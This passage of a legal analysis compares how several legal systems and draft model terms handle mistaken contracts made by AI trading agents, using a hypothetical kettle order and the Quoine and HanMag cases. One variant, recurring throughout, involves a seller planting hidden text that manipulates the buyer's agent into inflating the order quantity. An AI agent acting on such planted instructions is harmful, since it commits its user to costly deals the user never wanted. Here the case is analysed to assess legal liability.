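The argument from risk is weaker for consumers, who can't easily test an agent or negotiate its terms. The European Law Institute, a body of lawyers and academics that drafts model legislation, published model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts in 2025. These also start from attribution, so a contract that the assistant makes normally binds the consumer. But a consumer may be able to escape an act of the assistant that the consumer could not reasonably have expected. Under article 7(3) of the Model Law, surprise alone never defeats attribution, and the user has to rely on other rules. A shopper who asked for one kettle and got a pallet of them could therefore argue under the Institute's rules before turning to the law of mistake. Like the Model Law, the Institute's rules bind nobody until a legislature adopts them. The Model Law would give way to such rules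 because it leaves consumer protection law untouched.

The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act, of 11 November 2026, would regulate the agent's design instead. As Legal 500 describes article 26, a consumer must choose on first use whether to confirm every contract, only those that meet certain criteria, such as a price above a set amount, or none. Even a consumer who chooses none keeps all the usual consumer rights. If the agent's provider receives a payment for proposing a deal, or has any other conflict of interest with the seller, the agent must disclose this and ask for confirmation, whatever the consumer chose. Parliament and Council still have to agree on the text, and the rules would apply only 12 months after entering into force. If the rules take effect, a seller facing a consumer who denies having authorised a purchase could point to a recorded choice to let the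 agent buy alone. That would make it easier to justify attributing the purchase to the consumer, who would at least have been asked.

None of this helps the Hamburg retailer, which is a business.

### Who is bound in the kettle case

The wholesaler's listing is probably not an offer. Under the 2005 convention, a proposal open to anyone using a system normally counts as an invitation to make offers. So the retailer's agent made the offer when it ordered 500 cartons, and the wholesaler's agent accepted it. If the selling agent had instead quoted a price and quantity to this buyer alone, the quote might be the offer and the order the acceptance. The result would be the same, because each message counts as an act of the company whose agent sent it.

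In variant A, where nothing looked wrong on the seller's side, the contract binds the retailer to 500 cartons. The agent confused cartons with kettles, which is the sort of unexpected outcome that article 7(3) disregards. A German or US court applying its own law would very probably agree.

In Variant B, the selling agent's log also notes that the order was probably a mistake. Under plain attribution this changes nothing yet, because the note concerns what the wholesaler knew, not who placed the order. Agency law could make the note relevant at this stage. A seller that suspects an error can hardly claim a reasonable belief that the agent had authority to place that order, so the retailer might argue that it never made a contract. The retailer would still have to show that the software's note counts as the wholesaler's own suspicion. UNCITRAL considered a rule on how to establish a party's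 state of mind when software acts for it, but left the matter to judges.

The order is still the retailer's act in variant C, though that seems odd when the wholesaler planted the hidden text that pushed up the quantity. One could argue that the wholesaler was the one using the agent, at least for the extra 450 cartons. But UNCITRAL's guide treats interference by outsiders as one cause of unexpected actions under article 8, which applies only to actions that already belong to the party trying to disown them. Interference by the counterparty fits the same scheme. The retailer is better off accepting the order as its own and challenging it as the product of deception, where the wholesaler's conduct counts directly against the wholesaler. Until a challenge to the order succeeds, the retailer owes €190,000 in all three variants.

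## When a mistaken deal can be undone

The retailer never wanted 5,000 kettles, but that alone would not undo the deal in any of the legal systems compared here. The other requirements depend on which country's law the court applies. Under Singapore law, the court would mainly look at what the wholesaler knew. Under Korean law, the retailer's own carelessness could decide the case. Under German law, the court would look at the kind of mistake, and might let the retailer out of the contract if it paid for the wholesaler's resulting losses.

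### Singapore: the Quoine trades

The most detailed judgment on a mistaken deal between two machines is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran an exchange where customers swapped one cryptocurrency for another. It was also the exchange's main market maker, constantly posting its own offers to buy and sell so that customers had somebody to trade with. A program called the Quoter generated those offers from prices on other exchanges. B2C2, an English company, was a much smaller market maker on the same exchange.

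On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the Quoter. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped posting offers to trade ether for bitcoin. Nobody noticed, because the alert for such failures was off. By 19 April, customers had used up nearly all the old offers.

B2C2's software normally calculated its prices from the 20 best offers on the exchange. Its designer, a director named Maxime Boonen, knew the software would stall if there were no offers, so he gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, when the going rate was about 0.04. He had started with a much higher figure, then cut it to 50 and finally to 10. The software apparently posted offers at the fallback price quite regularly, and in a normal market everyone ignored them.

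Two customers had borrowed ether from Quoine to trade with. In the nearly empty market, Quoine's system calculated that they could no longer cover their loans, and it automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was soon B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold 309.25 ether for 3,092.5 bitcoin, about 250 times the ether's market value of about 12.4 bitcoin. One of the buyers had only about 13.5 bitcoin in its account. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued, because Quoine's terms described a filled order as irreversible.

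Quoine's main defence was that the buyers had been mistaken about the price. Singapore law has two rules on one-sided mistakes. At common law, a contract is void, as if it had never existed, when one side was wrong about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew it. Equity, a more flexible body of judge-made rules, can apply even if the other side only ought to have known, but that side must also have behaved unconscionably. The contract is then voidable, meaning it stands until someone sets it aside.

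Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until the morning. The commentators Low and Mik objected that if a court considered only what people knew at the moment of contracting, a company that traded by machine could never be found to have known of the other side's mistake, however obvious. The majority of four judges tried to answer this by looking at what B2C2's programmer, Boonen, had known. The program was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so the judges could infer his decisions from what it did. They asked whether Boonen, when he wrote in the fallback price, knew or should have known that only a mistaken trader would ever accept it, and whether he meant to profit from that. They would also count anything he learned later, up to the moment of the contract, because otherwise a company could spot the error and leave its program running.

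On the evidence, Boonen had neither the knowledge nor the intention. The trial judge found that he chose the price mainly to keep the software working and to protect B2C2 in strange market conditions. Boonen thought a sale at that price was unlikely and hadn't considered in any detail how one might happen. The judge called the design opportunistic but not sinister, and the majority saw no reason to disagree.

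The majority also thought that the buyers' mistake didn't concern a term of the contract, as the common law requires, but only the circumstances. The classic illustration is *Smith v Hughes*, an 1871 English case in which a racehorse trainer bought new oats believing that they were old. Even if the farmer knew this, the sale was binding unless he also knew that the trainer thought he was being *promised* old oats. In Quoine's case both programs had worked as designed. The buyers had wrongly assumed that the exchange wouldn't break down, but that assumption wasn't part of their contract with B2C2.

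### Lord Mance's dissent

The fifth judge, Lord Mance, would have let Quoine undo the trades. He asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. The answer was clearly that the system had failed, since B2C2 itself had emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". In his view, B2C2 could not in good conscience keep a windfall that it had recognised as an error at first sight. People who trade by computer accept some risks, he wrote, but not the risk of a contract that anyone would immediately see resulted from a malfunction.

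The majority rejected this kind of test as artificial, because both sides had chosen to trade without people and neither had bargained for a last look. Lord Mance replied that the majority's own test was artificial, because it required Boonen to have foreseen in 2016 that every sale at his price would be a mistake, and it ignored the market in which the sale actually happened. I think most traders would agree with him, but under his approach a company could not count on its overnight profits until somebody had inspected them. He limited this problem by granting relief only in equity, where a court can refuse it if an innocent third party has since acquired the goods or the money. That can happen quickly. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had already resold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges, although nobody argued that this should block relief.

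The retailer in the kettle case has a stronger claim than Quoine's customers in one respect, because its mistake was about quantity, which is a term of the contract, and its buying agent did not work as intended. But in variant A the retailer loses under either approach. The wholesaler set up its agent to sell at the ordinary price, not to profit from mistakes. The retailer also fails Lord Mance's test, because a reasonable trader would recognise a price 250 times too high as an error, but not a plausible order that happened to be ten times too large.

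### Korea: the HanMag options

HanMag, a Korean securities firm, traded options with software licensed from another company, whose employee entered the settings each day. On 12 December 2013, before the market opened, the employee typed 0 instead of 365, so the formula for an interest rate divided the days remaining by zero. The software should have used the result to set the highest price at which HanMag would buy and the lowest at which it would sell. Instead, it set no limits and followed the latest trades and the best quotes on the market.

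The Asia Business Daily's *'2013 Hanmaek Investment Securities Incident' Ends with Deposit Insurance Corporation Losing* describes a case in which trading software mispriced options. One option could be sold for 32.5 points or bought for 34.55, but HanMag's software offered to sell it for 0.51 or buy it for 62.65. The firm lost about 46 billion won and went bankrupt. Most of the firms on the other side of the trades gave the money back, but Cassia Capital, a Singapore company that had gained about 36 billion won, did not. Korea's deposit insurer, as HanMag's bankruptcy trustee, sued Cassia for 10 billion won of that and lost.

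The case ended nine years later with the Supreme Court of Korea's decision *2017다227264* (2023). Under article 109 of Korea's Civil Act, people can cancel a declaration if they were mistaken about an important part of it. Unlike in Singapore, the other side need not have known of the mistake. But people lose this right if their own gross negligence caused the mistake. The court defines gross negligence as a marked lack of the care normally expected, given the person's occupation and the kind and purpose of the transaction. Even grossly negligent people can cancel if the other side knew of the mistake and exploited it, because the bar exists to protect the other side.

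HanMag had been grossly negligent. As a licensed firm it had to check its quotes before submitting them, and it could delegate quoting only to a licensed dealer, which the software company wasn't. That left the exception. The trustee argued that Cassia had laid a trap by placing about 100 orders at prices where no sensible trader would deal. The courts were not persuaded. Cassia had submitted many of its quotes before the market opened, and it apparently used similar software for the rest. It had quoted in the same way for some time before and after that day. Some investors do buy options that pay off only if the market jumps, so there was an honest reason to offer them, and many of the disputed trades were close to the expected value anyway. The Supreme Court of Korea added that an abnormal price doesn't prove by itself that the other side knew of a mistake and exploited it. A court also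 has to consider how the market sets prices, its customs, the volume traded and who quoted first. (Korea later changed its exchange's rules on erroneous trades.)

Cassia and Boonen each won because they had an ordinary business purpose for a standing offer that happened to benefit from someone else's error. When nobody exploited the mistake, a Singapore court would hold the mistaken party to the contract, while a Korean court would release it unless it had been grossly negligent.

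The outcome for the Hamburg retailer in variant A would therefore depend on how careless it had been. It let software place orders with no cap on the total and no human check. A court might call that gross negligence in a business that buys goods professionally. But the rules that HanMag broke applied to securities firms, and no similar rule governs how a retailer supervises its purchasing software. The answer may also change over time, because leaving out a cap on the whole order will look much worse once most companies set one.

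### Germany: undoing the contract at a price

The rules in the *Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch*, Germany's civil code, are on their face the most forgiving of the three. Under section 119, people can avoid a declaration if they were wrong about what it meant or did not intend to make one with that content, provided they would not have made it had they known the facts and judged sensibly. Section 120 extends this to a declaration that a messenger or technical facility passed on incorrectly. People can avoid a declaration even if they were careless and the other side did not notice the mistake. The law treats an avoided declaration as void from the start.

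In exchange, section 122 requires the mistaken party to pay for the harm the other side suffered because it trusted the declaration, up to the amount the other side would have gained from a valid contract. Suppose the wholesaler would have made €5 on each kettle, or €25,000 on the whole order, and spent €12,000 sending the goods to Hamburg and back. The retailer pays €12,000 and avoids a loss of €81,000. If the shipping had cost €30,000, the retailer would pay only €25,000. It pays nothing if the wholesaler knew of the mistake or missed it through negligence.

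Under section 121, the retailer must declare the avoidance without culpable delay once it learns of the mistake. According to bevh, the German e-commerce trade association, courts have treated about 14 days as the outer limit, and in 2004 a court in Hamm gave a large online retailer no more than four. Under section 144, a party that confirms the contract can't avoid it afterwards. A retailer that discovered the error and started reselling the surplus at €20 a kettle to limit its losses might well have confirmed the purchase.

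### Slip or misjudgment?

German law also limits which mistakes can undo a deal, much as *Smith v Hughes* does by separating terms from circumstances. It distinguishes a mistake in declaration, where someone says something other than what they meant, such as by typing an extra zero, from a mistake in motive, where they say exactly what they meant but for a bad reason. A shop that orders 5,000 kettles because it overestimates demand has made a mistake in motive, so it has to keep them. The retailer's case therefore depends on which kind of mistake an AI agent makes when it orders the wrong amount.

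Two decisions of Germany's Federal Court of Justice, compared in Ackermann (2013), point in different directions. In the first, from January 2005, an employee entered a price of €2,650 for a notebook computer. Faulty software copied it to the shop's website as €245, a customer ordered at that price, and the shop's system accepted automatically. The court treated the wrong price like a typing error that still affected the automatic acceptance, and let the seller avoid the contract.

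The second, from June 2009, concerned warrants, securities whose value in this case depended on the price of gold. The published terms gave a ratio of 1.0 instead of 0.1, which made the warrants ten times as expensive for the issuer. The issuer's trader had forgotten to enter a ratio, and staff at another firm entered the figure for silver instead. Because they typed the number they intended, the court found only a mistake in motive, and the issuer could not avoid the terms.

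The wholesaler would rely on the gold warrants case. Its lawyer would argue that the buying agent chose 500 cartons and wrote 500 cartons, so the message contained what the agent "meant". The retailer would rely on the notebook case, because a person had set the quantity at 500 kettles and software changed it to 500 cartons before the order reached the wholesaler.

The retailer has the better argument. In the gold case, the trader hadn't thought about the ratio, so nobody at the issuer had decided on 0.1 for those warrants and the computer system had no correct figure to distort. The retailer had given its agent a figure. If it had only told the agent to buy enough kettles for Christmas, and the agent had forecast sales of 5,000, there would have been no gap between what the retailer said and what it meant, only a bad forecast. The more an agent decides for itself, the fewer of its errors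 a German court can treat as mistakes in declaration.

Ackermann's explanation of the notebook case supports this. The court said the mistake "continued" until the acceptance, but probably nobody at the shop had any belief about the price in that message. He argues that the court was really attributing the pricing employee's mistake to the company, and that it was right to do so. In his view, a company that splits a declaration among several people and machines should be neither better nor worse off than a person who does everything alone.

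A buyer working alone who mistook the unit of sale could avoid the order. In 1978, a court in Hanau let a school out of an order for 25 gross of toilet rolls, or 3,600 rolls, because the deputy head who signed it did not know that a gross is 144. By Ackermann's standard, the retailer should get the same treatment, since a human buyer could also have mistaken cartons for kettles. But by the same standard, a company should bear the risks that it creates by the way it organises its declarations and could remove by organising them differently. If an agent ordered 5,000 kettles for no reason that anyone could reconstruct, the wholesaler could fairly say that a person would not have made that error, and that the retailer chose to take the risk.

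### Article 8 of the Model Law

The UNCITRAL Model Law has an optional rule for such cases in article 8. A party can't rely on an action of the other side's automated system if two conditions hold:

1. The party whose system acted could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the first party did not expect it.

The article softens the default rule that users bear the risk of what their systems do. UNCITRAL's guide applies it to programming faults, transmission errors, and systems that work as designed but still produce something odd. It doesn't cover a person's typing error on a website, which has a separate rule in the 2005 convention. The parties can agree that the article won't apply.

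Article 8 avoids the German puzzle because a court wouldn't have to classify the agent's error as a slip or a misjudgment. According to the guide, an action is unexpected if the party, had it known of the action from the outset, would not have made the contract or would have made it only on fundamentally different terms. The retailer fits that description well. But the first condition is objective, so the court would look at what a retailer in its position could have expected, given any information it had about how the agent works. Tests in simulated shops have found that wrong quantities are a common failure of shopping agents. If the agent's supplier warned its customers about such errors, the retailer's case against the wholesaler might be weaker.

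The second condition raises the dispute in Quoine again. The guide refers to a reasonable person "in the same situation as the party", and nobody at B2C2 was watching at midnight on 19 April 2017. Article 8 would have helped Quoine's customers if the reasonable person is assumed to read the trades as they happen, but not if that person is also assumed not to be watching. The article does not specify which assumption applies.

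Article 8 also has a narrower effect than avoidance. The wholesaler could not rely on the order, which might mean that there was no contract or only that a particular term was not part of it. The article imposes no duty to compensate, but article 8(2) allows other national rules to apply, so a German court could still order compensation under section 122 if Germany ever adopted the Model Law.

### The kettle case under the four tests

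| | A: nothing looked wrong | B: the log notes a probable mistake | C: hidden text raised the quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore (majority in Quoine) | The contract stands | It probably stands, unless an employee saw the note in time | No contract, if the hidden text caused the order |
| Korea | The retailer can cancel, unless it was grossly negligent | It can cancel even if grossly negligent, if the note proves that the wholesaler knew of the mistake and exploited it | It can cancel |
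| Germany | It can avoid the contract if it acts promptly, but must compensate the wholesaler | It can avoid the contract, and owes nothing if the wholesaler should have read the note | It can avoid the contract for deception and owes nothing |
| Model Law, article 8 | The contract stands | The wholesaler probably can't rely on the order | The wholesaler can't rely on the order |

Variant C is the easiest case in theory. A wholesaler that plants text to push up quantities has set up its side to exploit a mistake, which the majority in Quoine looked for in Boonen's design and didn't find. In Germany the retailer can use section 123, on deception, which gives it a year to avoid the purchase instead of a few days. The wholesaler might object that it deceived no person, since nobody at the retailer read the text. If that objection succeeded, the retailer could fall back on section 119, and would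 owe no compensation because the wholesaler knew about the mistake. The retailer's position is harder if an outsider planted the text, for example on a marketplace. Under section 123, it could then avoid the purchase for deception only if the wholesaler knew or ought to have known about the deception.

In Variant A, the retailer's loss depends on which country's law applies. The retailer loses €81,000 under Singapore law, might lose nothing under Korean law, and under German law pays whatever the wholesaler spent in reliance on the order.

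### Whose knowledge counts when nobody read the log

If a human sales clerk had written the note in variant B and accepted the order anyway, the wholesaler would probably lose under all four tests. Singapore courts treat wilful blindness, or shutting one's eyes to the obvious, as actual knowledge, and under section 166 of the German Civil Code, a representative's knowledge counts instead of the principal's. But a language model wrote the note, and no employee saw it.

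The majority's test in Quoine gives little help, because it depended on the program being deterministic. Boonen had chosen the number 10, so a court could ask him why, but nobody chose how the selling agent would respond to an order for 500 cartons. It's also unclear who the programmer would be. The wholesaler wrote the instructions, a supplier built the agent, and a model developer trained the underlying model, and none of them had this order in mind. If the test applied anyway, a court would always find that nobody knew of the mistake, and companies that sell through AI agents would have the immunity that Low and Mik warned about. The trial judge in Quoine expected the law on knowledge to develop, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

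A court could instead treat the note as the wholesaler's own knowledge, by analogy with the clerk. This rule is simple and stops companies from profiting by not reading their agents' logs. But a log entry is weak evidence of knowledge, because some agents might attach the same warning to one large order in five, nearly all of them genuine. The rule would also reward a wholesaler that tells its agent not to record doubts. And it would apply to both sides, so in Germany the few days the retailer has to avoid the contract could start when the buying agent logs an odd total, before any employee has heard of the order. In Korea, an ignored warning could help to prove that the retailer was grossly negligent.

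The more workable approach is to ask what the wholesaler ought to have known. If a business runs an agent that can flag suspicious orders, but doesn't arrange for anyone to read the flags or for the agent to pause, it has missed the mistake through its own carelessness. This test fits the second condition of article 8 and German law, where it decides whether the retailer pays compensation. It does not fit Singapore's common law rule or Korea's exception for exploitation, which both require actual knowledge. In Singapore the retailer could turn to equity, but would also have to show unconscionable conduct.

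Lord Mance's test would make the note less important, because the court would ask what a reasonable trader would have concluded from the messages themselves. If the buying agent had written that its user needed 500 kettles for its shops and then ordered 500 cartons, any salesperson would have questioned the order, whether or not the software did. If the messages contained only the order, the note that it was probably a mistake may have been a lucky guess.

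UNCITRAL considered pointing judges to factors such as a system's design and the circumstances in which someone put it into operation, then left this question to them. But a judge can weigh a log only if the parties produce it, and the retailer may never see this one because the wholesaler's supplier may hold the only copy. The guide acknowledges that information about how a system operated may be unavailable, particularly when an outside company runs the system and the law protects the information from disclosure.

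## Rules agreed in advance by exchanges and trading partners

It took almost three years to settle whether the Quoine trades stood, and nine to settle whether the HanMag trades did. On US stock markets, an official with the power to cancel a mistaken trade normally has to act within half an hour. Officials can move that fast because market members agree beforehand on which mistakes to undo. Companies that trade through AI agents can agree on such rules in a contract, and a platform can set them for everyone who trades there.

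### The trades the exchanges cancelled in 2010

On 6 May 2010 US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, in what is now known as the flash crash. The Dow Jones index of large companies lost 573 points in five minutes and regained 543 in about a minute and a half, according to *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* (2010) by Mary Schapiro, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets.

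Some shares sold for a cent, including one that opened and closed that day above $40. Market makers sometimes posted placeholder offers, such as a bid of one cent, assuming no order would reach them. When the serious buyers withdrew, orders to sell at any price were matched with the placeholders. B2C2's fallback price in the Quoine case was much like these placeholders.

After the close, the exchanges agreed to cancel every trade made between 2.40 and 3 p.m. at a price at least 60% away from the last trade at or before 2.40. The final count, in Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments*, was 20,761 trades in 326 securities. About 70% of the securities were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of investments and trade like a single share, according to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).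 (The CFTC regulates US futures markets.)

The exchanges cancelled only trades at least 60% away from the 2.40 price. An investor who had sold a $40 share for $16 therefore got it back, while one who had sold it for $17 did not and was left $23 worse off. *Self-Regulatory Organizations* (2010), a notice in the Federal Register, explains that the exchanges had published lower guidelines but could choose a higher cut-off. They chose 60% only after the event, so nobody trading that afternoon could have known which trades would be cancelled. The late decision also hurt people who had made no mistake. A trader who had bought the $40 share for $15 and resold it for $30 had the purchase cancelled while the sale stood, and had to find a replacement at around $40.

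In September 2010 the SEC (2010) approved fixed cut-offs for cancelling trades. Trading in a large company's share would pause for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes. Exchanges would then cancel trades that were too far from the price that had triggered the pause: 10% for shares up to $25, 5% for shares up to $50, and 3% for shares above $50. For an error that hit more than 20 stocks where no such pause applied, the cut-off was 30%.

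### Knight Capital's $460 million

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost over $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012 because of a software error. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the error in detail.

A technician had copied new code to seven of Knight's eight order servers. The eighth still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders switched it on. The function was built to count the shares it traded and stop once an order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the function. The server kept sending orders for 45 minutes. Knight made more than four million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 small customer orders. It was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and short positions of about $3.15 billion.

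The New York Stock Exchange found irregular trading in 140 shares and cancelled trades in six of them, according to City AM's *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*. One was Wizzard Software, a tiny company whose shares had closed at $3.50 the day before and rose to $14.76. Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital trading malfunction spooks trading on New York Stock Exchange* lists the cut-off for cancelling its trades as $4.68, so the exchange cancelled a sale at $14 but let one at $4.60 stand.

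Knight had to keep nearly all the remaining trades because the cancellation rules depended on price, and the prices were close to normal. Knight's mistake was about quantity, as was the mistake in the kettle order, since €38 was a good price for a kettle. A cancellation rule copied from the stock exchanges would therefore leave the Hamburg retailer with all 5,000 kettles.

Knight was much better placed to stop the error than the strangers who traded with it. Since 2011 an SEC rule had required brokers to run automatic checks that block erroneous orders and orders that would take the firm over a preset total. Knight's price check blocked some orders more than 9.5% away from the market price. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but orders kept going out after the account passed it. Knight also had no kill switch, meaning a procedure for shutting down the faulty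 router.

From 8.01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's systems also sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the obsolete function. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. They resemble the unread note in variant B, except that the firm that ignored these warnings was the one making the mistake.

Knight paid a further $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule on automatic checks. In an earlier statement quoted by the law firm CMS (2012), Schapiro said that clearly defined rules on which trades to cancel had given the market certainty. That certainty mostly benefited the traders on the other side of Knight's trades.

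### Price bands, kill switches and default funds

Cancelling trades always hurts somebody who has already resold, so US markets now try to prevent bad trades. They set price bands that move with recent prices, and a share can't trade outside its band. If a share is stuck at the edge of its band for 15 seconds during normal trading hours, its exchange pauses trading. Pauses can be very short. During the flash crash, the price of the main stock-index future rebounded just after an automatic five-second halt.

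Since 2022 the bands have largely replaced cancellation in normal hours. The exchange operator MIAX (2022) told its members that trades inside the bands would stand, with a few exceptions such as a fault in the exchange's own systems. Outside normal hours, officials can still cancel trades. FINRA, the body through which US brokers regulate themselves, sets out the test in *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*. An official compares the price with the last sale before the trade. The cut-off is a difference of 20% for shares up to $25, 10% up to $50 and 6% above that. The official generally has 30 minutes to act after becoming aware of the trade, or until trading starts the next day in extraordinary circumstances.

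US exchanges were due to begin overnight trading on 6 December 2026, mostly to serve investors overseas, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). The price bands for those hours are wider. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) describes a floor 20% below the lower of the official close and the last sale at 7.45 p.m., and a ceiling 20% above the higher of the two. If a share closes at $50 and climbs to $55 on evening news, it can trade overnight between $40 and $66. The exchanges use two prices because the closing price may be out of date by the time overnight trading starts.

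The Korea Exchange made similar changes in 2014, after HanMag. It introduced derivatives price limits that adjust to the market during the day, and a kill switch that lets a firm withdraw all its open orders at once. It also gave itself the power to grant relief for very large errors without the consent of the firms that had gained. HanMag had been unable to get that consent from Cassia.

Price rules determine who owes what, but a firm that has made a huge mistake may be unable to pay. Exchanges usually deal with this through a clearing house, which stands between the buyer and the seller and owes each what the other promised. It collects deposits from its members and contributions to a common default fund. When HanMag couldn't pay, the exchange paid the firms on the other side, partly out of such a fund. No one guarantees payment for the kettle order in this way, so if €190,000 bankrupted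 the retailer, the wholesaler would have to claim alongside the other creditors.

None of these rules requires anyone to work out the intention behind a program's actions or what its owner knew, as the judges in Quoine and HanMag had to. But the rules depend heavily on how stock markets work. Every order comes through a member firm that has accepted the rules and can lose its licence. Each share has a recent price, so an official can measure an error against it in seconds. Officials also decide before the shares have been delivered, and when an error runs over several days, FINRA's officials can't cancel a trade that has already settled. The same share trades in many places, so decisions need to be consistent, and FINRA generally follows an exchange that cancels trades in the same share at about the same price and time.

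### Model terms for companies that trade regularly

Two companies can write their own rules, and the European Law Institute and UNCITRAL are drafting model terms for them to copy. The latest draft, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), is dated 28 May 2026, and the Institute's governing bodies haven't approved it. The project runs until March 2027 and will extend to consumers, according to the Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*. An expert group has also been helping the European Commission with model terms for AI contracting since July 2026, according to the Commission's *Innovative technologies and data in contracts*.

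The Institute's draft is meant to let companies adopt the substance of the UNCITRAL Model Law without waiting for a state to enact it. They would normally put the terms into a framework agreement, a contract that governs their later orders. The Hamburg retailer and the Singapore wholesaler, for example, could have signed one before the kettle order.

The parties would first decide which agents may trade under the agreement, which the draft calls "eligible automated systems". They can list them by name, set technical specifications, set functional requirements, or admit anything suitable for making or performing contracts. They also choose what happens if one of them uses some other agent. The agreement may not cover what that agent does, which leaves the matter to ordinary law, or it may treat using the agent as a breach of contract. A third option is that the company that used the wrong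 agent is bound by whatever it did and must also cover the other side's losses. The parties can add that such a company may not argue in its defence that the outcome was unexpected. A list of names gives the most control but goes out of date quickly, because suppliers keep replacing the model inside an agent. After an update in California, the retailer's agent could stop matching the list without anyone in Hamburg noticing.

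The next choice is what counts as an "unexpected outcome", and the draft offers three definitions:

- **Option A** compares the agent's action with the limits and purposes written in the contract. If the agreement allows orders of up to €200,000, the kettle order is within them and the retailer has no complaint. With a limit of €20,000 it would have one.
- **Option B** asks what the parties could reasonably expect from that sort of system. This is the most flexible version and the least certain. Since shopping agents are known to get quantities wrong, the wholesaler could argue that ten times too many kettles is a regrettable but quite ordinary result.
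- **Option C** compares the action with the settings or objectives that the user gave its agent in accordance with the contract. The retailer asked for 500 kettles and got 5,000, so the order is unexpected.

Option C suits the retailer best, but it lets the retailer undo a sale because of an instruction the wholesaler has never seen. The retailer would have to prove what it typed, and the wholesaler would want to be sure that nobody had edited the instruction since. Under a companion term, each side promises that its agent's settings match the limits in the contract. A poor price within those limits doesn't count as unexpected under option A or C, so a user can't rely on either option to escape a bad bargain.

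With a definition in place, the parties decide who bears the consequences. The starting point is the usual one, that each company answers for its own agent. The four options then treat unexpected outcomes differently:

| Attribution option | Effect of an unexpected outcome | Notice to the other side |
|---|---|---|
| A | The user isn't bound | None required |
| B | The user can object, but needs the other side's agreement to be released | Prompt, so that both can review the action |
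| C | The user isn't bound, but may choose to be | Prompt, whichever it chooses |
| D | The user isn't bound | Prompt, or the user stays bound |

Option B doesn't use the three definitions. It has its own test, which is whether the user could reasonably have expected the action.

Options B and D give very different results in the kettle case. Suppose the parties chose definition C and attribution option D, and the retailer's staff spot the order the next morning and write to Singapore at once. The term releases the retailer from the whole order, so it avoids the €81,000 loss but has to reorder the 50 cartons it did want. The wholesaler loses its profit on the other 450 cartons, which at €5 a kettle is €22,500. If the goods have already left, it also pays to bring them back. Under German law the retailer would have to compensate the wholesaler for this expense, but the draft terms contain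 no such duty, so a wholesaler would be wise to ask for one.

If instead the retailer finds out when a lorry arrives three weeks later, it is probably too late, and the retailer is back to losing €81,000. This is uncertain because the draft doesn't define "prompt" or specify whether the time runs from the order or from the moment somebody notices the order. The two companies should write down a number of hours. Option C has a larger gap, because it requires notice without specifying what happens if none arrives.

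Under attribution option B, the retailer can write just as quickly, but both sides review the order and the wholesaler is free to refuse. The retailer then owes €190,000 and has a surplus that loses it €81,000. It may not have to bear the full loss, because the wholesaler only stands to make €22,500 on the surplus. If the goods are still in Singapore, both companies would be better off if the retailer paid any sum between €22,500 and €81,000 to cancel the extra 450 cartons. But the wholesaler can hold out for a sum near €81,000 that it has done nothing to earn.

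These results are the same in variants A and B of the kettle case, because neither option depends on what the wholesaler knew. The parties therefore have no need to argue about the unread log in this part of the dispute, though it may still matter in others. They promise not to challenge a contract merely because no person supervised the agent, but they keep every other ground that the applicable law gives them. A retailer that fails under option B could still try to avoid the order for mistake. In variant C, where the wholesaler planted hidden text, the retailer could plead deception, and would need to, because option B would otherwise give the dishonest wholesaler a veto.

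Options C and D also give the retailer an incentive to wait and see how prices move before deciding whether to keep a mistaken order, a choice the wholesaler doesn't have. If kettle prices jump that week and the surplus turns out to be worth €45 apiece, the retailer can keep the order by accepting it under option C or staying silent under option D. If prices fall, it can give notice and get out of the order. A short deadline is the main protection against this, which is one more reason to set it in hours.

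The draft terms also apply only between the companies that sign them, and the drafters note that other people's interests stay as they were. If the retailer's agent had already resold 2,000 of the kettles to a discount chain, releasing the retailer from its purchase wouldn't release it from that sale. Nor would the terms affect the retailer's position against the supplier in California, whose own contract probably contains disclaimers.

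### Platform rulebooks

A framework agreement makes sense for companies that expect to trade often. For everyone else, a platform can supply the rules. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner also meant their terms to be used this way. Buyers and sellers accept the platform's terms when they join, and those terms govern how their agents deal with each other. The retailer and the wholesaler would be bound by the same rules without ever having been in contact. Card networks do something similar for payments.

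A platform that wants the power to cancel trades has to write it into its rules in advance. Quoine had not done so, and B2C2 sued it over the trades it cancelled. The US exchanges could cancel 20,761 trades in 2010 because their rules already allowed it, although they only chose the cut-off for cancellation that day.

A marketplace could copy other exchange rules besides cancellation. Because it handles many sales of the same kettle, it could block a listing at €3.80 when everyone else charges €38. It could also hold an order for an hour if it is ten times larger than anything the buyer has ordered before. That would have caught the retailer's mistake, but it wouldn't work for new customers, who have no order history. Finally, it could collect deposits from sellers and use them to pay buyers when a seller disappears, much like a default fund.

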